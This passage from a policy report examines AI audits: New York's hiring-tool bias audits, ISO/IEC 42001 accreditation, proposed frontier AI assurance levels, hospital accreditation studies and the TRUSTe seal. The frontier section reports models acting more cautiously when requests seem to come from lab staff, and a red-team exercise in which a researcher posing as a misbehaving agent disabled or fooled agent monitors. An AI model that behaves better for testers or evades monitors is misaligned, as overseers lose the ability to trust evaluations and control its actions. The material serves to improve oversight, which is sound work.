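If 50 more people applied to our employer without stating their sex, the women's rate could be from 30/150 = 20 per cent to 80/150 = 53 per cent. With the men's rate held at 40 per cent, the impact ratio would be between 0.50 and 1.33. Of the published ratios for which the researchers could do this calculation, 70 per cent could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the others, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

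### What employers published

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the audits, much as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants through this search and a follow-up survey. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York, 14 had posted a report. Most of the employers came from a list of those that hire Cornell graduates, so the figures may not hold for shops or warehouses. The list also included employers that the researchers already knew had posted an audit, which probably raised the rate.

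The law makes it impossible to know how many of the roughly 95 per cent of employers with no published audit broke it. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives Fernhill's score a weight of 40 per cent and two other factors 30 per cent each needs an audit, but one that weighs all three equally does not. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, and applicants have no formal way to challenge the decision. Of 26 firms that answered the researchers' survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has decided that its tool is exempt, or is hiding a bad result, a situation that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

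The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8, and several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool. This is what one would expect to see if employers were hiding bad results, but it doesn't prove that they are.

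Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, which gave them 44 reports covering 116 audits. At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53 per cent of the audits. This figure is not comparable with the other study's nine ratios in 386, because it counts audits rather than individual ratios. A full audit has 23 ratios, three of which are 1.00 by definition. If each of the other 20 independently had a 3 per cent chance of falling below 0.8, nearly half of all audits would contain at least one low ratio. So the 53 per cent does not mean that half of the tools discriminate, particularly when some of the groups are tiny. All the low ratios involved race or combinations of race and sex, and none came from comparing men with women alone.

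The quality of the audits is more worrying. About 16 per cent of the reports used test data, and in some cases the auditor had made up applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the results contained no information about the tool. Auditors are supposed to compare each group with the most selected one, so no ratio should exceed 1.00. In 54 per cent of the audits at least one ratio did, so the auditors must have used a different group for some comparisons. One auditor "passed" tools in audits that lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything.

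Groves and colleagues' 17 interviews with auditors and other experts help explain these weaknesses. Only employers have duties under the law, so auditors had to persuade vendors to hand over data, and non-disclosure agreements made this harder. One auditor said that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick the rows of data that gave excellent results. Others described clients who collected no data on sex or ethnicity and concluded from this that their software could not be biased. DCWP forbids auditors to guess these characteristics, but some inferred them from names anyway. One client had assumed that half of its applicants were women because half the population is. The interviewees may not represent all auditors, since some auditors with published audits declined to take part.

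### Enforcement since 2023

DCWP has relied on complaints, which works badly when applicants do not know that software has ranked them. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published an audit of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff found 17 cases of possible non-compliance among 32 companies, whereas DCWP had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints. DCWP had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The 17 cases are only possible violations, because the Comptroller's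 staff also had to judge from outside whether the law applied.

DCWP promised to adopt most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells bias audits and so has an interest in stricter enforcement. A new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission, has since made algorithmic decisions one of the agency's priorities. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the agency has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026), an October article in The Chief, describes Levine's strategy as enforcing existing laws. Through the City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026),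 the city council has also ordered a study of how such tools affect employees. None of these steps changes what a bias audit has to measure or who decides whether an employer needs one.

Federal policy has moved the other way. According to *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026), a June 2026 federal memo argued that enforcement against disparate impact (unequal results without proof of intent) contradicts the main federal statute on job discrimination. If federal agencies follow the memo, employers will face less risk when they publish a low ratio and have less reason to correct it.

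### What a bias audit misses

Even an honest audit of the right tool may not reflect hiring at the employer that posts it. When data is pooled from several employers, most of the applicants may have applied to other companies, for other kinds of job and under different cut-off scores. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer posting the audit. They also found apparently identical results in the reports of several employers that used tools from the vendor HireVue. This may have been lawful, because the rule allows pooling, but a reader would have assumed that each report came from a separate audit.

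Pooling can hide discrimination as well as dilute it. Suppose one employer using the software selects 20 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men, and another selects 40 of 100 women and 20 of 100 men. Together they select 60 of 200 women and 60 of 200 men, a ratio of 1.00, though each employer has a ratio of 0.50.

The software also changes. If Fernhill has version 4.2 audited in February and retrains it in April, employers can cite the February audit until the following February, because the law treats an audit as valid for a year and does not require a new one after an update. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Without version numbers, they could not tell whether a changed ratio reflected a new model, new applicants or chance, and some of the 2024 reports appeared to reuse the previous year's data. For a product that changes every month, it would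 make more sense to require a new test after each substantial update than a yearly audit.

Auditors can also miss disparities that affect people who belong to two groups. Suppose a tool selects 30 of 100 white men, 50 of 100 white women, 50 of 100 Black men and 30 of 100 Black women. The overall selection rate is 40 per cent for men, women, Black applicants and white applicants, so the ratios by sex and by race are all 1.00. Yet Black women have only three-fifths the chance of white women. An audit under New York's rule would detect this disparity because the rule requires ratios for combinations of sex and race, but it would not detect the same pattern among older women or disabled Black applicants. Adding age or disability to the rule is difficult because each added characteristic splits the applicants into smaller groups, whose selection rates have larger standard errors.

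Finally, the impact ratio measures only one kind of harm. Software that picked applicants by lottery would score close to 1.00 in a large sample, but it would be useless to employers and unfair to the best applicants. Equal selection rates can also hide unequal error rates. The law also does not cover software that searches a database of CVs or invites people to apply. If Fernhill's software invites mostly men and then treats all applicants alike, the audit will not reveal the imbalance in invitations.

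### Why a narrow audit can still be worth having

A bias audit requires little more than counting and division, so it is easy to repeat and check. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes software that the audit firm Eticas.ai built to streamline compliance. If an employer publishes the number of applicants and the number selected, anyone can recompute the ratio and its standard error. Gerchick and colleagues could expose random test data and missing demographics only because the law required employers to post the reports on public websites, and a general certificate of "responsible AI" would not have included figures they could recompute.

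Some employers also changed their practices. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that audits had led clients to document their systems and discuss them internally, and that some clients gave full access to their data after a first result looked bad. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to help by making employers measure what their tools do and ask whether they need them. One firm in their survey had stopped using such tools for New York jobs. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that others had also backed away from the tools, even without enforcement. It is unclear whether applicants benefited, because the recruiters who replace the software may be more biased and do not have to be audited.

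One auditor described the law as a flawed but necessary first attempt. Many of its faults look fixable without a more ambitious kind of audit. Gerchick and colleagues recommend version numbers, calculations that show how much the missing data could matter, and a public register of all audits. Employers would have to register an audit before using a tool. Wright and colleagues would apply the law to any software that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. With mandatory registration and this broader scope, an employer could no longer exempt itself by describing its hiring process differently, and DCWP could look for violations by comparing vendors' customer lists with the register.

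## Accrediting a whole organisation

Even with a register and a wider scope, each of New York's bias audits would still cover only one tool and one set of past applicants. An employer choosing a supplier may care more about whether Fernhill will test its next version properly and how it responds when a customer reports a fault. An auditor can answer those questions only by examining the company.

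### What the auditor examines

At Fernhill, an auditor might begin with responsibilities. The company should be able to name the person who can stop a release, and ideally an occasion when that person did. The auditor would then read the risk assessments to see whether staff considered older and disabled applicants before a release or filled in the form afterwards. Fernhill's records should let an outsider tell which data went into a version, who tested it and what the tests showed. To check incident handling, the auditor could pick one employer's complaint and follow it from the first email to the correction and the warning that other customers should have received.

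An accreditor needs to know different things about a deployer: whether recruiters know when to overrule the ranking, whether anyone stops managers from using the software for jobs on which Fernhill never tested it, and whether a rejected applicant can reach a person with the power to change the decision.

It is easy to check that a written rule exists. Finding out whether staff follow it takes dated records, interviews and some luck. Suppose Fernhill requires a bias test before every release, but staff skipped it for 4 of last year's 40 releases. An auditor who checks 5 releases at random will miss all 4 with probability

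(35 × 34 × 33 × 32) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.57,

which is the chance that all 4 are among the 35 releases the auditor did not check. Checking 20 releases cuts this to about 5 per cent. If Fernhill picks the releases, the calculation no longer applies and a clean result means little.

### ISO/IEC 42001 from application to renewal

In December 2023, two international standards bodies published ISO/IEC 42001, the first international standard for an "AI management system". An AI management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control its work on AI. Standards bodies call approval under the standard a certificate, but this report treats it as accreditation.

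A company does most of the work of certification before the audit. *The 8 steps to certification*, a guide by the large certification firm DNV, tells companies to set up a management system, audit it internally and have senior managers review it. DNV's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* also suggests a "gap analysis", in which the certifier points out weaknesses so that the company can correct them before the official audit. This helps beginners, but the certifier may later have to judge corrections that it prompted.

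Fernhill would then choose a certifier and agree on the scope, which is the parts of the business and the AI systems the certificate will cover. The number of audit days depends partly on how many employees are in scope, according to the consultancy Elevate Consult. ISO/IEC 42006, a companion standard for certifiers, covers how to set audit time and when to suspend or withdraw a certificate (iTeh Standards, *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*).

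The audit has two stages. The auditor first spends a day or two reading the documents to see whether the company is ready. The auditor then checks whether the system works as the documents describe. *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework*, from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, puts this second stage at one to three weeks. The auditor presents any "nonconformities" (failures to meet the standard) at a closing meeting and recommends for or against certification. The company has to address the nonconformities before it gets the certificate.

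A certificate lasts three years. The auditor returns in the second and third years for surveillance visits, which concentrate on the parts of the standard about operating, evaluating and improving the system and test only a sample of the standard's listed controls. Each visit takes a third as long as the first audit, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. If Fernhill's first audit took nine days, it would have fifteen days of auditing over the three years, and then a full audit to renew the certificate.

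A certificate's scope matters a great deal to anyone relying on it. Amazon's cloud division announced one in November 2024 that covered only four named AI services. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced a certificate in January 2025.

Within its scope, a certificate is evidence that the company's procedures met the standard and that staff followed them in the cases the auditor looked at. It does not show that any product is accurate, safe or fair. Fernhill could hold a certificate while its software recommended half as many women as men, if the company's own procedures set no limit on that gap or the auditor's sample missed it.

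Cost estimates are poor. AuditXYZ's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Artificial Intelligence Management System*, a guide on an anonymous website, gives a typical cost of $30,000 to $200,000 and a timeline of 4 to 12 months, without separate figures for small firms. A firm with annual sales of $1 million would spend 3 per cent of them at the bottom of that cost range, while a firm with sales of $100 million would spend 0.2 per cent at the top. Small firms need fewer audit days, but they still have to write procedures and keep records, and that work probably shrinks less than their sales do.

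### Why audit the companies behind the most advanced models

Fernhill sells one product, but companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run many models at once, some of which the public never sees. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) presents a detailed plan for auditing such companies. Miles Brundage, who also led the 2020 proposal on trustworthy AI, now works at AVERI, a think tank that promotes these audits.

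The plan covers "frontier" AI, which the group defines as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. Auditors would verify a company's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. They would look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft or leaks of models and data, and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. The group checked this list against 300 recent entries in a public database of AI incidents, and it covered all those that involved frontier AI and did very significant harm. The plan leaves out wider effects on society, such as people losing skills they hand over to AI.

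The main argument for auditing the whole company is that a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error" and describe four ways it can happen. An auditor may examine a well-guarded public chatbot while the company's staff use a more powerful internal model with fewer restrictions. The auditor may also test the right model in the wrong setup, and so miss that it becomes more dangerous when the company gives it a new tool or loosens a filter. Safe parts can add up to an unsafe whole, as when a model refuses a harmful request in one conversation but helps with pieces of it in several others. Finally, a company may protect its public product well but secure its stored model weights poorly, and a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the safeguards. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two frontier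 companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen.

Better feature audits would catch many errors of the second and third kinds without an audit of the whole company, if auditors tested the complete product as customers use it and repeated the test after every major change. But no audit of a public product can reveal an unsafe internal model or a badly guarded server. The case for examining the whole organisation is strongest for risks like these, which lie outside anything the company sells.

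An auditor would therefore examine three things together: the models and the software around them, the computing hardware, and how the company makes decisions. Hardware matters because training a large model takes a lot of computing power. A company that cannot account for all the computing power it used may not understand its own activities, or may be hiding a model.

### Four levels of assurance

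Auditors can conclude more when they have more time and access, so Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs). The costs below are their rough estimates.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can conclude | What the auditor can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months. Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off; some internal documents; a few interviews. | Standard tests of this system revealed no glaring problem. | Abilities that only skilled probing brings out, gaps between documents and practice, other systems, any concealment. | $300,000–$600,000 |
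| AAL-2, moderate | Months. Partial access to the inside of several systems; samples of logs and training data; decision records; past incidents; interviews across departments. | The company ran its own tests as described and followed its release rules in the areas examined. | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud. | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years. Full access to all models and relevant records, and authority to examine anything. | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size. | Deception that defeats the monitoring itself, tampered hardware, collusion. | Several million dollars a year |
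| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Several independent teams, surprise inspections, tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware. | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat. | Evasion methods that nobody has foreseen, unknown flaws in cryptography. | Several million dollars a year |

The level describes how sure the auditor is of its conclusions, so an AAL-4 audit could establish with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. But published results will probably tend to be favourable, because the plan lets companies fix problems before publication.

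The biggest practical step is from AAL-1 to AAL-2. At AAL-1 the auditor accepts most of what the company says without checking it, and Brundage and colleagues concede that such work would not count as an audit under some other industries' standards. At AAL-2 the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests, compares decision records with what staff say happened, and uses statistical signatures to confirm that the model being audited is the one customers use. But the auditor still assumes that the sample is representative and that nobody at the company is lying. Dropping the second assumption requires far more access, so at AAL-3 the auditor follows major decisions as the company makes them and reads internal messages about safety. AAL-4 borrows from arms control treaty verification and could one day let the United States and China check on each other's companies.

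The group recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 it thought AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of the year and the two highest levels might be feasible during 2027, if investment began soon. Several of the authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they have an interest in a larger market for audits.

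Companies will resist handing over weights and unpublished research. The plan borrows solutions from company mergers, where a small team inspects secrets in an isolated environment. It also suggests that auditors work on monitored devices or at the company's offices. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw a negative conclusion. Findings should also expire. An auditor might review governance once or twice a year, examine each training run or release when it happens, and monitor the live product automatically.

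Auditors mainly need access to people, according to Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that auditors who receive a million documents achieve no more than auditors who receive none. An audit team also needs a specialist for every role on the development team, which makes the shortage of qualified auditors worse. But auditors who work alongside staff for years may become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, called one proposal to embed evaluators in companies "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

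The levels mainly guard against companies that mislead auditors, but models can mislead auditors too. Krywko describes an experiment in which the non-profit lab Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. Models answered somewhat more cautiously when the requests seemed to come from AI lab staff. The effects were small on average, but a model that behaves better for testers could mislead both an honest company and its auditor. Auditors would look for some behaviour of this kind from AAL-2 upwards, though nobody has a reliable way to detect it.

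### The first pilots

Brundage and colleagues count one assessment that predates their plan among the first AAL-1 audits. In that assessment, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's own AI.

METR then ran a broader pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The pilot covered the risk that AI agents working inside these companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and to non-public information on how staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, asked which non-public details it could publish, and then wrote a public report that the companies had no right to veto.

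A METR researcher also spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher played a misbehaving agent and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, although the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. Testing a product on sale could not have revealed this weakness.

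METR discloses what the companies got in return. Any of them could have left the pilot without public notice before approving the release of its information, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company joined and then withdrew. The companies could remove non-public details, and METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. METR says it made such choices partly because it needs good working relationships with the companies it assesses.

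The pilot falls between the first two levels of Brundage and colleagues' scale. It covered several models and internal practices at each company, which goes beyond AAL-1, but much of the evidence came from what the companies chose to share. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that AVERI plans pilots of its own but does not intend to become a regular auditor. In December 2026, six companies promised the White House that they would hire an outside auditor by the end of the month, though Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they set no date for finishing the audits.

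### Evidence from hospitals

AI accreditation is too new for anyone to know whether it is associated with better conduct. By contrast, accreditors have inspected hospitals for decades, and researchers can count deaths and readmissions. A hospital needs either accreditation from a private body or an inspection ("survey") by a state agency to receive payments from Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people. About three-quarters of hospitals pay for accreditation, and the Joint Commission holds more than 80 per cent of the market.

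*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that had chosen the state survey instead. It used records of 4.2 million admissions of people aged 65 or over for 15 medical conditions and six kinds of surgery, and adjusted for differences between patients and between hospitals.

| Outcome | Accredited | State survey |
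|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of 5 | 3.2 | 3.4 |

The gap in deaths from medical conditions was 4 patients in 1,000, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 to 8. Its p-value of 0.03 missed the researchers' threshold of 0.0125 (the usual 0.05 divided by four, for their four main comparisons), so they concluded that accreditation was not associated with lower mortality. The figures do not rule out a small benefit, but only the difference in medical readmissions was clear. Patients were slightly happier at the state-surveyed hospitals. The choice of accreditor made little difference. Deaths from medical conditions were 10.1 per cent at hospitals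 accredited by the Joint Commission and 10.3 per cent at those accredited by its competitors. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* (2026), which compares the Joint Commission with DNV, also reports few differences.

Such comparisons mix two things:

observed gap = effect of accreditation + gap that would exist without it.

The second term is selection. If richer hospitals both seek accreditation and provide better care, accredited hospitals will look better even if accreditation does nothing. The two groups differed in size, with about 93 per cent of the state-surveyed hospitals having fewer than 100 beds, against 34 per cent of those accredited by the Joint Commission. The researchers could adjust only for differences they could measure. They expected selection to favour the accredited hospitals, which makes the small gap more disappointing.

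However, the state-surveyed hospitals could expect an unannounced inspection every year, whereas the Joint Commission came every 18 to 36 months. The study therefore compares private accreditation with government inspection, and it cannot show whether either is better than nothing, which is often the alternative for AI companies.

*Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) provides the strongest evidence that inspection itself changes behaviour. It compared patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during unannounced Joint Commission visits with patients admitted in the three weeks before and after. Healthcare Dive reported that 7.03 per cent of patients admitted in inspection weeks died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 per cent in the other weeks. At major teaching hospitals, the rate fell from 6.41 to 5.93 per cent. Selection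 is unlikely to explain the difference, since each hospital was compared with itself and did not choose the inspection week. Staff seem to have been more careful during inspections, but accreditation did not make this last, and mortality returned to its earlier level once the inspectors had left.

Other studies that follow the same hospitals over time disagree. *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* found that deaths from heart attack and stroke fell in South Korean hospitals after they gained accreditation. But treatment may have been improving everywhere at the time, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate that trend from the effect of accreditation. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* (2024) used a comparison group to address this and found no significant overall improvement.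 It also raised the possibility that deaths in hospital increased. *Impact of joint commission international accreditation on occupational health and patient safety* (2025) describes research on 23 measures of quality and compliance, in which compliance dropped immediately after the accreditors' visit but did not keep falling.

Reviews of the whole literature are more favourable. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* (2021) covers 24 studies of patient outcomes, of which 15 found benefits, 5 found no benefit and none found overall harm. But this count gives weak and strong studies equal weight. Brubakk, Vist and colleagues (2015), in *A systematic review of hospital accreditation*, described the evidence for accreditation as sparse.

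Defenders of accreditation object to how researchers measure its effects. Pellegrini (2019), replying to the study by Lam and colleagues, argued that researchers should measure the outcomes accreditation is designed to improve. The argument has some merit, because accreditors look mainly at structures and procedures, and any effect is likely to appear there. *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures* (Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues, 2011), written mostly by Joint Commission staff, compared hospitals on 16 measures of the care they gave and found that accredited hospitals did marginally better. But patients want to survive and rejected applicants want a fair decision, so if accreditation improves only procedures, its sellers should not advertise it as proof of anything more.

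### When accreditation adds something to feature audits

Suppose one in ten of Fernhill's draft releases is biased, and its pre-release test catches 90 per cent of those. About 1 per cent of the releases that reach customers will then be biased (0.01/0.91). If staff skip the test half the time, the figure is nearly 6 per cent (0.055/0.955). If they run it every time but it catches only 30 per cent of the biased drafts, the figure is about 7 per cent (0.07/0.97).

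An auditor who reads Fernhill's written procedure would give all three versions of the company the same result. One who checks a random sample of releases would notice the skipped tests, but would approve the company with the bad test, which has the worst record of the three. To find that problem, the auditor would have to run the test on software with a known bias and see whether it detects the bias. The hospital results would make sense if accreditors were good at spotting missing procedures but less so at spotting ones that do not work.

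Accreditation can therefore be worth more than feature audits when a company releases new versions faster than outsiders can test them, or when the risks come from its internal models, security or complaint handling. In both cases the auditor needs to choose the sample, interview staff without their managers and repeat some of the company's own tests. If the company chooses the scope and the evidence, and the auditor mostly reads documents, the auditor is certifying the company's paperwork rather than its practices.

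Kalkar and colleagues' warning about extending findings from one version to a whole brand still applies. An accreditor could partly address it by doing full feature audits on a few releases each year, picked at random and without notice. Fernhill would then have to treat every release as one an outsider might examine, and Barnett and colleagues' results suggest that this matters more than a scheduled visit every year or two. For a small firm with a single product that rarely changes, a feature audit alone is probably cheaper and gives buyers more information.

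## Voluntary demand: customers, insurers and investors

Accreditation under a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary, so Fernhill will pay for it only if it expects a benefit such as extra sales, cheaper insurance or easier fundraising. How much buyers can learn from Fernhill's certificate depends partly on which other firms also choose to get one.

### When a certificate separates good firms from bad ones

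Let B be the value of accreditation to a firm, and let c(good) and c(bad) be the amounts that a good and a bad firm must spend to pass. Accreditation separates the two kinds of firm if

c(good) < B < c(bad).

The signalling condition holds when accreditation is worth more than a good firm would spend to get it but less than a careless firm would have to spend. Suppose Fernhill already tests every release and would spend $60,000 on the fee and some paperwork, while a careless rival would have to spend $200,000. If accreditation is worth $100,000, only Fernhill applies, so a buyer can tell them apart by the certificate alone. Neither firm applies if it is worth $40,000. Both apply if it is worth $300,000, and the outcome then depends on how the rival spends its $200,000. If the rival hires testers and repairs its software, it has become a good firm, which is an excellent result. If it hires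 consultants to write convincing documents, the certificate no longer distinguishes the good firm from the careless one.

Auditors also make mistakes. Suppose that applying costs any firm $60,000, that good firms pass 95 per cent of the time and that bad firms pass 30 per cent of the time without improving anything. A firm gains on average by applying if its chance of passing multiplied by B, the value of accreditation to the firm, exceeds $60,000. This happens once B is above about $63,000 for good firms and $200,000 for bad ones. So a bigger reward for accreditation, which its supporters generally want, can make the certificate less reliable by attracting bad firms that hope to pass by mistake.

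The mix of applicants can matter more than the audit's accuracy. The table shows 1,000 firms, half of them good, with the same pass rates.

| | Every firm applies | A fifth of good firms and all bad firms apply |
|---|---|---|
| Good firms accredited | 475 | 95 |
| Bad firms accredited | 150 | 150 |
| Share of accredited firms that are good | 76% | 39% |
| Share of other firms that are good | 7% | 54% |

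In the right-hand column, a buyer is better off picking a firm *without* a certificate. The auditor is no worse than in the left-hand column, but most of the good firms have not applied. Economists call this adverse selection. If all the bad firms apply, a certificate is evidence that a firm is good only when more than 0.30/0.95, or about 32 per cent, of the good firms apply too.

Good firms may well choose not to seek certification, because a company that customers already trust gains little from a certificate. An unknown or disreputable company may gain a lot, so certification can benefit less deserving firms more.

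### The TRUSTe privacy seal

This happened with TRUSTe's privacy seal, one of the best-known labels on the early web. TRUSTe, a San Francisco company, sold the seal to websites to display on pages where visitors registered or paid. Microsoft and eBay showed it. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) checked whether sites with the seal were safer than sites without it.

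The data came from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. Its software entered a different email address in each online form and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed downloadable programs on virtual computers to look for spyware. Edelman matched the results for about half a million popular sites against the membership lists of TRUSTe and a stricter rival, BBBOnLine.

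| | Sites | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 (5.4%) |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 (2.5%) |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 (1.0%) |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type of web address, and also among sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail a test.

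BBBOnLine required applicants to join a local chapter of its parent organisation and examined them in detail, while TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments. Edelman thinks this explains BBBOnLine's better record, but three bad sites are too few to show that its seal meant much. Among sites with downloads or forms, its members did slightly worse than others, though the difference was not statistically significant. BBBOnLine later closed the privacy seal to new applicants, having issued only 631 certificates.

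TRUSTe's membership also seems to have deteriorated. None of its 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 1.8 per cent of 1,467 members two years later and 3.4 per cent of 1,554 in January 2006. Edelman judged the earlier members by their later behaviour, so the trend would be misleading if many sites had changed. Respectable founding members may have given the seal a good name, and users may have been slow to notice when worse sites joined, which would explain both the deterioration and how a seal that is worthless to users can survive.

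In reply to an early version of the study, TRUSTe (2006) said that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every certified site had to change something first. Both claims are consistent with Edelman's result, because Edelman measured how safe the certified sites were, not how much TRUSTe had improved them. A certifier can improve every site it approves and still end up with a group that is worse than average, because worse sites are more likely to apply.

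Two stronger reasons for caution are that Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board and that SiteAdvisor's tests did not match TRUSTe's rules, which allowed a site to send its users hundreds of emails a week. One certified site, Maxmoolah, shared addresses so widely that a single registration led to 485 emails in a week, as its privacy policy permitted. Edelman defends the comparison by arguing that users took the seal as a general sign of good business practice. If they did, even a correctly awarded seal misled them. TRUSTe's terms and conditions prohibited users from relying on its certifications.

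Edelman also doubted that TRUSTe enforced its rules. TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none of them required a member to change anything. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, a post announcing the research, Edelman pointed out that certifiers earn a fee for each certificate but nothing for turning an applicant down.

In November 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a case against the web privacy firm TRUSTe. The company had promised to recheck its members every year, but the FTC alleged that it failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013 (FTC, 2015). *Feds say Web privacy firm deceived consumers* (Bailey, 2014) reports that TRUSTe also let websites describe it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit business in 2008.

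TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle, less than $200 for each skipped check. Its largest members had been paying up to $7,999 a year for the seal. The final order banned the company from misrepresenting its certification process and required it to keep, for ten years, detailed records of its work under a children's privacy law. Visitors to the unchecked sites saw the seal even though the review behind it had not taken place, but the FTC did not say that those sites had mistreated anyone.

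### Business customers

Large companies may be the most promising source of voluntary demand for AI audits, since they place big orders and employ people to question suppliers. Before buying Fernhill's software, a bank might send a questionnaire about its security, training data and testing. The audit firm Schellman, which has an interest in selling an alternative, says these custom assessments slow purchases down. Suppose 40 customers a year each send Fernhill a questionnaire that takes 25 hours to answer, and an hour of staff time costs $80. Answering them would cost $80,000 a year, so a certificate that halved the work would save $40,000 a year, not counting revenue from any new customers it attracted.

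A careless firm has as many questionnaires to answer as a careful one, so a certificate would save it just as much paperwork. Saving paperwork is a good reason to buy a certificate, but the certificate separates careful firms from careless ones only if the audit is hard for careless firms to pass.

Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, see a precedent in SOC 2 reports, where outside auditors describe how well a company protects its customers' data. No law required these reports, but large buyers began to insist on them, and suppliers who wanted their business had to comply. A similar requirement for AI could reduce adverse selection, because good firms could no longer skip accreditation. If it made every firm in the earlier example apply, the share of accredited firms that are good would rise from 39 to 76 per cent, even if the audits did not improve.

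The buyer still has to read the report. Avani Desai, Schellman's chief executive, warns in the opinion article *Schellman CEO* (2026) that customers can mistake a narrow audit for a broad endorsement. Desai says they need to know who did the work, which safeguards the auditor examined and what the auditor left out. Otherwise, an employer might accept a report on the security of Fernhill's servers as evidence that Fernhill's rankings are fair.

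### Insurers

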